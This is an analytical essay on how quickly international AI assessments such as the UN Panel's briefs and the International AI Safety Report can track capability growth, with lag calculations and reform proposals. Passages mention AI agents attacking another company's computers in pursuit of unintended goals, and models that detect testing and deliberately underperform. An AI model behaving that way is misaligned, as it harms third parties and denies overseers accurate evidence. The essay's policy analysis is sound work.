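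The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI appears to have added no new facts about the incident. It combined METR's findings with both companies' disclosures and with earlier research on how training can produce goals that developers did not intend. It distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and declined to predict a severe loss of control. It also argued that failures can cross borders and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which a review of one company's agents could hardly show. The Panel drew possible responses from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but recommended none of them.

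That adds something useful for a minister, but it means the Panel's speed depends on other organisations. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had stayed silent, or METR had had no access, the Panel would have had little to synthesise.

The Panel saved some time by publishing an "advance unedited version", and promised to post revisions at the same address and keep the earlier versions available. The date suited the diplomatic calendar, because world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week and the Security Council met on AI two days later with Bengio present. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, thematic briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

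In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the brief's framing rather than its facts. They object that the Panel chose this case first and treated it mainly as a failure of the model. They argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do", and that the company that gave it a fixed goal and weak limits should be held responsible for the result. They also criticize the Panel and some of its sources for reading the agents' written reasoning as evidence of human-like motives.

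The complaint is partly unfair. The Panel acknowledged that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, attributed the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices and discussed civil liability, including how hard it can be to prove causation. It also warned that it used words like "goal" as shorthand for observable behaviour. But the complaint does identify a weakness of fast assessment. A brief on one event rests on very few sources, so if METR misread the agents' messages, the Panel probably did too. An annual report can compare one investigation with many others.

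### A brief with no deadline of its own

The second thematic brief, published around 20 November 2026, covered AI capacity-building, meaning how countries can acquire the skills, data and institutions to benefit from AI. It did not respond to a particular event. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found that countries can build this capacity in several ways besides developing frontier models. AI built for specific tasks has already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Many systems that work well in English do worse in underrepresented languages, and countries can measure the gap using tests written with native speakers.

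Conclusions like these should hold for years. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports another that a new model release would hardly change: data and their governance offer the greatest scope for reuse but currently attract the least investment.

This brief came out just before the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN co-hosted on 23 November, and addressed a subject of obvious interest to the developing countries that had pressed for more influence over the Panel. That is a fair use of the format, but because speed was not the reason for publishing it as a brief, it does less to keep the evidence current. One claim is also hard to reconcile with the first brief. According to Xinhua, the Panel says that countries relying on narrower systems or adapted open models can "sidestep many AI risks". They may avoid some risks of running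 frontier models themselves, but by the Panel's own argument in September, they remain exposed to agents that others run.

### The next annual report

The Panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Neither brief was meant to update the July report's test scores or growth rate, so the Panel's newest scores will be about a year old by then.

The members will have had about 14 months since their first meeting, compared with four for the Preliminary Report. They will also have to agree on a fuller text and, if Bengio's plan for outside consultation goes ahead, hear from more people before publishing it.

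## Proposals for faster assessment and their limits

Since 2023, researchers and officials have proposed several ways of getting newer evidence to governments. Some would shorten the time between reports or the time spent writing them. Others address evidence that only companies hold or that no one has produced yet.

### A fast report alongside a slow one

The most detailed proposal was published in August 2024, five months before the first full Safety Report, and drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held with AI governance researchers at Oxford. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that no single organisation could produce an assessment that was both up to date and acceptable to governments worldwide. Involving more governments slows the work and gives them more to disagree about.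 Relying on peer-reviewed papers protects quality but excludes the newest results, many of which companies keep private.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would lead a broad report every several years, which governments would help write, much as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. The UN could formally request the yearly report to use in its own, but either report could be published before the other was finished.

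Governments instead created the UN Panel, which resembles the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, a model that Pouget and colleagues thought would work less well for AI. Governments review that committee's drafts but do not approve them, which suits a fairly stable science. Pouget and colleagues feared that a scientist-led UN panel on AI might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The Panel's September brief on loss of control suggests that it hasn't diluted this material much. The worry about legitimacy looks better founded, since governments have no say in the Panel's wording.

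There are now two fairly fast assessments, but no slow one that governments own. The Safety Report still lacks the permanent host that Pouget and colleagues wanted. One candidate was the network of national AI safety institutes, which had technical staff and ties to companies but few members outside rich countries. The network has since weakened, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), because the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments.

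Another option is a panel with less political authority and fewer procedures, as Ho and colleagues suggested. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving the lead to a large machine-learning conference. No government could hold up a scientific society's report, and researchers might trust it more. But NeurIPS meets once a year, so putting it in charge would not by itself make reports more frequent.

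### What a shorter interval buys

The table applies the lag formula using METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months. As before, $p$ is the number of months from evidence cut-off to publication, and $n$ is the number of months until the next report.

| Schedule | $p$ | $n$ | Average age | Growth by then | Oldest age | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, with government approval | 6 | 12 | 12 months | 10 | 18 months | 32 |
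| Yearly | 2 | 12 | 8 months | 4.7 | 14 months | 15 |
| Every four months | 2 | 4 | 4 months | 2.2 | 6 months | 3.2 |
| Every four months, written in two weeks | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 months | 1.6 | 4.5 months | 2.4 |
| Constant publication | 2 | 0 | 2 months | 1.5 | 2 months | 1.5 |

When the doubling time was seven months, a yearly report was behind by a factor of 2.2 on average. The doubling time is now shorter, so a report would have to come out every four months to do as well. Pouget and colleagues considered the yearly report the fast one, but it is now slow, although their wording, "at least yearly", allows for more frequent reports.

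Even if a report is updated constantly, readers still miss growth by a factor of 1.5, because each update takes two months to write. A report that comes out every four months and takes two weeks to write does almost as well, and would probably be much easier to produce. Government approval hardly mattered on a six-year cycle, but on a yearly one it now more than doubles the growth that readers miss.

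These factors apply only to the time horizon. Other abilities may be improving more slowly, so the table is closer to a worst case than to a description of everything an assessment covers.

### Living reviews and triggers

Medicine has tried something close to constant publication. *Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott et al., 2014) proposed that reviewers keep searching for new studies and add them as they appear. Most medical evidence goes out of date more slowly than evidence about AI. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 reviews and found that the median review lasted five and a half years before new evidence made an update necessary, though 7% were already out of date when published.

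Covid-19 was a harder test of living guidelines. On 16 June 2020, researchers at Oxford announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among severely ill patients. The World Health Organization (WHO) published its living guideline on steroids 78 days later, on 2 September, slower than the Safety Report's 65 days from cut-off to publication. The living format helped more afterwards, because WHO could revise one recommendation without reopening the others. In November 2020 it advised against the antiviral remdesivir for hospital patients. By April 2022, when more trial results were available, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness at high risk of hospitalisation.

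This would be harder for AI. Trials of a Covid drug mostly measured the same few outcomes, such as death, so reviewers could combine new trials with old ones. AI researchers have to replace their tests as models master them, and METR's new time horizons already use different tasks from its old ones. Reviewers would spend much of their time working out whether old and new results are comparable. The UN Panel's July report is the closest thing to a living review so far, though its updates have come as separate briefs.

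AI could do some of the work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI-assisted screening of literature may have cut workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings. If screening takes a quarter of the two months between cut-off and publication, which is a guess, a 60% saving would bring publication forward by nine days and lower the four-monthly report's factor only from 2.2 to about 2. AI that also drafted text and checked figures would save more. But the panel would then depend on a few companies' models to summarise evidence about those companies' models, so people would still need to check the passages on safety, and that checking probably takes longest.

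Another approach is to publish in response to events. The Panel did this with its September brief, but it decides case by case what deserves a brief. Its list of possible future topics includes worthwhile subjects that aren't tied to specific events, such as the environment, child safety and financial markets.

A fixed trigger would be more predictable. A panel could be required to publish a note whenever the best measured time horizon doubled. If each note took two months to write, then at the current rate notes would come every 3.6 months, and the latest one would be behind the best measurement by at most a factor of about 2.9 (2 from the doubling, times 1.47 from growth during the writing). If progress slowed, notes would come less often without anyone having to renegotiate the schedule. But the trigger depends on one measure, which may stop working or fail to capture the risks that governments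 care about.

### Evidence that does not reach the writers

All of these schemes deliver existing evidence faster, but the "evidence dilemma" arises when governments have to decide before the evidence exists. The UN Panel stresses the danger of waiting, while Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also warn that governments that act early may entrench policies that do not work. The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". The remedies it discusses are better tests, ways of examining what happens inside models, and monitoring after release, not faster publication.

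The lag formula leaves this stage out. If it takes $u$ months for evidence of a new capability to reach the writers, the average age becomes

$$u + p + \frac{n}{2}$$

In the Safety Report's second edition, the figure for the 50% time horizon was apparently about three months old at the cut-off. At the current doubling time, a three-month delay multiplies the growth that readers miss by 1.8, however often a report is published. For a report published every four months, the missed growth rises from a factor of 2.2 to about 3.8. With the same delay, a panel that wrote instantly and published constantly would still be behind by a factor of 1.8.

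Assessments are delayed partly because companies use models internally before releasing them. Bengio and colleagues say that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones, so outside researchers may be testing models that the developer has already surpassed.

Companies also choose much of what outsiders learn about their models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data developers decide to share. The UK has one of the best-known government testing bodies, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that a company can refuse it access to a model before release and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public about the refusal.

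The tests themselves are failing in ways that faster assessment won't fix. Models score nearly perfectly on a growing number of them, so the scores no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models have memorised published answers. Others detect when they are being tested, and in experiments models have deliberately done worse than they could. If a model's test results conceal a dangerous ability, even a panel that reports every month will keep missing it.

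Some evidence also becomes available only after people use a model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same as before on standard tests. In another study they cite, models that did well on tests gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Collecting that many interactions takes time, even if the findings are written up quickly.

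Publishing speed matters more for results that outsiders can measure soon after a model's release, such as scores on coding tasks, than for findings about danger, where it is probably not the main constraint.

### Incident reports and embedded evaluators

Several recent proposals aim at this earlier stage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop, discusses the appeal of an IPCC for AI but warns that governments have pressed the IPCC towards conservative estimates, and that AI developers would have similar reasons to play down risk. It calls for a neutral centre that collects information about risks and helps companies share it rapidly. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes common testing tools and takes WHO's system for reporting epidemics as a model. It also proposes regular updates to safety standards, citing the IPCC as an example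 of "dynamic policy updates", though the IPCC's slowness makes it an odd example.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised the same ideas at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he called for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

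Shared incident reports would shorten $u$ directly. Near misses are especially useful because they can reveal a problem before it does much harm. But the framework is still only a call for talks. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, asked governments to develop it within a year. At the current rate, the tasks AI can do would become ten times as long in that time. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). That should make it easier to agree on, but companies could also ignore it more readily.

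Many countries would also struggle to contribute. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and other emergencies, while low-income countries have six. Existing databases at the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology help. But the UN Panel notes that developers have no common standard for analysing how people use their models without invading privacy. When people download an open model and run it themselves, its developer may be unable to see how they use it.

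Evaluators embedded in AI companies can get information more directly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to bank examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

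People in this position can see unreleased models and may notice results that a company would not volunteer. They might also help assess models that detect when they are being tested. The UN Panel describes training a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest, and says that outsiders can check this on closed models only with deeper access.

This is probably the most promising of the recent changes, but it is small, covering only two developers, and it depends on the companies' goodwill. METR works at both, so a mistake in its methods could affect what people believe about each. Neither arrangement gives the UN Panel or the Safety Report team a right to see findings before publication. Pouget and colleagues proposed trusted intermediaries that would collect company data, remove what is sensitive and pass on the rest. Embedded evaluators could do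 this for international assessments, but the agreement would have to provide for it.

### The case against speed

Faster assessments are hard to review as thoroughly, since fewer people check a document that takes two weeks to write. The first Key Update seems to have had lighter review than the full reports, and the UN Panel released its September brief unedited. A short note can make up for this by sticking to a few measured results and showing how uncertain each is. This works for a test score, but less well for a judgement about why an agent attacked another company's computers, where reviewers with different views are most valuable.

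Early findings will sometimes be wrong. Dated versions and prominent corrections help, and WHO's changes of advice on remdesivir show that a respected body can revise its view in public. But a parliament that has written an early finding into law may need years to change it, while a doctor can prescribe differently the next day. Governments can therefore more safely use early findings for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as ordering more tests, than for permanent rules.

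Frequent deadlines also narrow participation, because they favour people with spare time, good English and contacts at leading companies. The UN Panel worked at a pace in its first four months that many scientists could not keep up for years. Pouget and colleagues would answer that a small team can handle the fast report if the slow one is open to everyone. That division is reasonable for measurements that few countries can make anyway. But the people who choose the measurements still decide what governments worry about.

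The point about government ownership is harder to answer. Negotiating a text can build agreement that good evidence alone cannot. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations describes a "fragile equilibrium" between scientific freedom and political relevance, without which such institutions lose authority. Letting governments comment without a veto preserves part of this balance. Ireland's representative dissented from the Safety Report's interim edition because its tone seemed too negative, and the report came out on time with the dissent included. But a government that has only commented on a report can disown it more easily than one that approved every line, as the United States showed when it declined to back the second edition.

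More frequent reports can leave a busy ministry less well informed, because it may not have time to read three a year on top of the briefs. Someone who checks a four-monthly series once a year, at a random time, finds evidence that is four months old on average and relies on it until the next check. Over that year, the evidence is on average 10 months old, compared with 8 months for someone who reads a yearly report the day it appears. A single page that replaces the previous version and lists what has changed would avoid most of this problem.

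Most findings don't need the faster schedule. A quantity that doubles every five years grows by only about 10% in eight months, so a yearly report describes it well enough. Evidence on slow-changing subjects, such as jobs or education, gains more from wide consultation than from speed. Panels could leave those subjects in a slow report and limit the fast one to a few pages on what the newest models can do and which incidents have occurred.
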